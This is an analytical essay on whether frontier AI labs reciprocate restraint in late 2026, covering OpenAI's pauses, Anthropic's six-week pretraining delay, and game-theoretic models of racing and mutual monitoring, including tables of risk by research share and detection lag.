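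OpenAI also had an internal reason to consider a pause. Demand for Astra had used up so much of its computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Training and serving customers use the same chips, so a lab that is turning customers away gives up less by pausing. Nobody has produced evidence that the shortage influenced OpenAI's decisions, but a rival with spare chips might have been less willing to follow.

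### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the passage, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He says that no incident caused it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from improving models to projects such as alignment, and that its current models remain on sale.

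If Anthropic really would have started in November, it gave up a lot by delaying alone. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay does not look like a response to OpenAI's pauses, the second of which had ended two months earlier. Amodei presents it, along with other measures, as evidence that Anthropic believes in the principles it wants Congress to make law. A lab that expects a law to bind its rivals later has a reason to hold back first, even if it doubts that they will follow voluntarily.

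Amodei expects rivals to copy good practice because they compete for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He gives no names or dates, so outsiders cannot check this.

Anthropic announced a smaller restriction in the same essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this far too little. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total only twelve weeks. A two-week wait would be nearly useless for testing whether rivals respond, because nobody outside a lab could distinguish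 a response that short from an ordinary delay.

### If one lab slows and the others are free to race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what rivals would do if one lab restrained itself. The model covers three labs and starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A larger share gets the lab to the end of this period sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three labs.

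At full speed, each lab spends half its computing power on this research, the period lasts 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The table shows what would happen if one lab spent less, or if a common rule held all three to the same share.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share its rivals choose | Risk if only one lab is restrained | Risk if all three are |
|---|---|---|---|
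| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals also slow down in this model, but only partly. In the last row, which uses the share that would be best for the labs jointly, one lab's restraint achieves 27 per cent of what the common rule would.

The rivals slow down out of self-interest. When one lab has almost dropped out, each of the other two has about a one in two chance of winning the prize instead of one in three. By Gan's equations, arriving a month earlier then adds about 2.3 per cent to a lab's expected payoff, down from 2.5 per cent, so each lab has slightly less reason to hurry. But if one lab holds back only a little, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab would keep without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less.

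A common rule works much better because when all three labs must move at the same speed, none can improve its chance of the prize by going faster. A racing lab also ignores two-thirds of the harm its speed may do, since that share falls on its rivals. For both reasons, racing labs will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the danger 33 times as much as labs under a common rule would require.

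By the same reasoning, Gan expects that the White House accord will not slow the race. If the labs put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety instead of 5, they would respond by raising the share for research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall only to about 54 per cent.

These percentages are illustrations. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore assumes a fast race and cannot be evidence that there is one. Each lab also picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it cannot slow down on condition that a rival does the same, or speed up again if the rival cheats. This rules out the conditional behaviour that largely determines whether labs return restraint.

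### If labs can watch each other

That behaviour can occur in Fudenberg and Koh's model, described earlier, when risk is at intermediate levels and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Martin says the real labs are in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" and explains that neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. That explanation fits the intermediate case better than a true prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab would race even with the assurance.

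Slowing down alone is still unprofitable in their model if the rival is determined to race. In one example, a leading firm that lets its rival catch up and then resumes racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. Both firms will keep pacing only if each expects the other to race as soon as it discovers cheating.

Hidden progress weakens that threat, though pacing can survive if the lag before a rival sees new progress is short. Suppose that a year of development at full speed multiplies a firm's own profits by 2.7 and its rival's by 0.41, so that if both race, their profits grow by about 10 per cent a year. Safety research advances half as fast as capability can, and the firms discount future profits by 15 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh's equations then give the longest lag at which pacing can last:

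| Yearly rate of disaster while capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag before a rival sees new progress |
|---|---|
| 4% | None: the firms race even without a lag |
| 6% | 2.6 months |
| 10% | 11.5 months |
| 20% | 31 months |
| 50% or more | Any lag |

At a rate of 6 per cent, firms cannot sustain an agreement if they keep their models secret for three months, but they can if they show them to each other after two months. At very high rates, a firm holds back to protect its own profits, so secrecy no longer matters.

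The model assumes that a system creates no danger until its developer deploys it, but OpenAI's accidents happened during testing and training. If undeployed models are dangerous too, a firm that cheats by racing in secret risks disaster before it has earned anything from its lead, which should make agreements somewhat easier to keep. But real agreements would have to cover more than two firms, including some in China.

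In the cooperative equilibrium, the firm that is behind races at full speed until it draws level, while the leader may wait for it. So if one lab pauses and another does not, it is hard to tell whether the second is refusing to cooperate or catching up before it slows down too.

### The exchange of December 2026

The latest exchange is about how much labs can see of each other's progress. In November, Pachocki published a record of how OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that no lab pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was "responding in kind".

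This reaction was openly declared, which is unusual because labs rarely publish such figures. It may also help make pacing possible later, if labs go on to publish figures for models they have not yet deployed. But Anthropic matched only the disclosure and has not adopted the limit. Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. One difficulty is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so a lab could respect a limit on pretraining and still make its models much more capable. OpenAI had promised more detailed proposals on pacing in October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which called for collective action by labs together with government intervention.

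Berkowitz found no similar change in attitude in China, and Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese labs, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. That plan depends on a US pause making China more willing to agree to one, and nothing that happened in 2026 tests this.

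Six months also could not have produced a firm answer about the American labs. Only two of them announced pauses in frontier training, both were under public pressure, and OpenAI acted after accidents of its own. Overlapping pauses would not have proved much, because if two labs that ignored each other had each stopped for two weeks at a random time in those 26 weeks, their pauses would have overlapped about one time in six.

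Anthropic's delay is a more useful test case because the company has said when it meant to start and when it now expects to. By 4 December its rivals had known about the delay for only four days. If one of them postpones a training run in the coming months, evaluators inside that lab could find out whether Anthropic's delay was the reason, provided the lab lets them see its schedule and publish what they learn.
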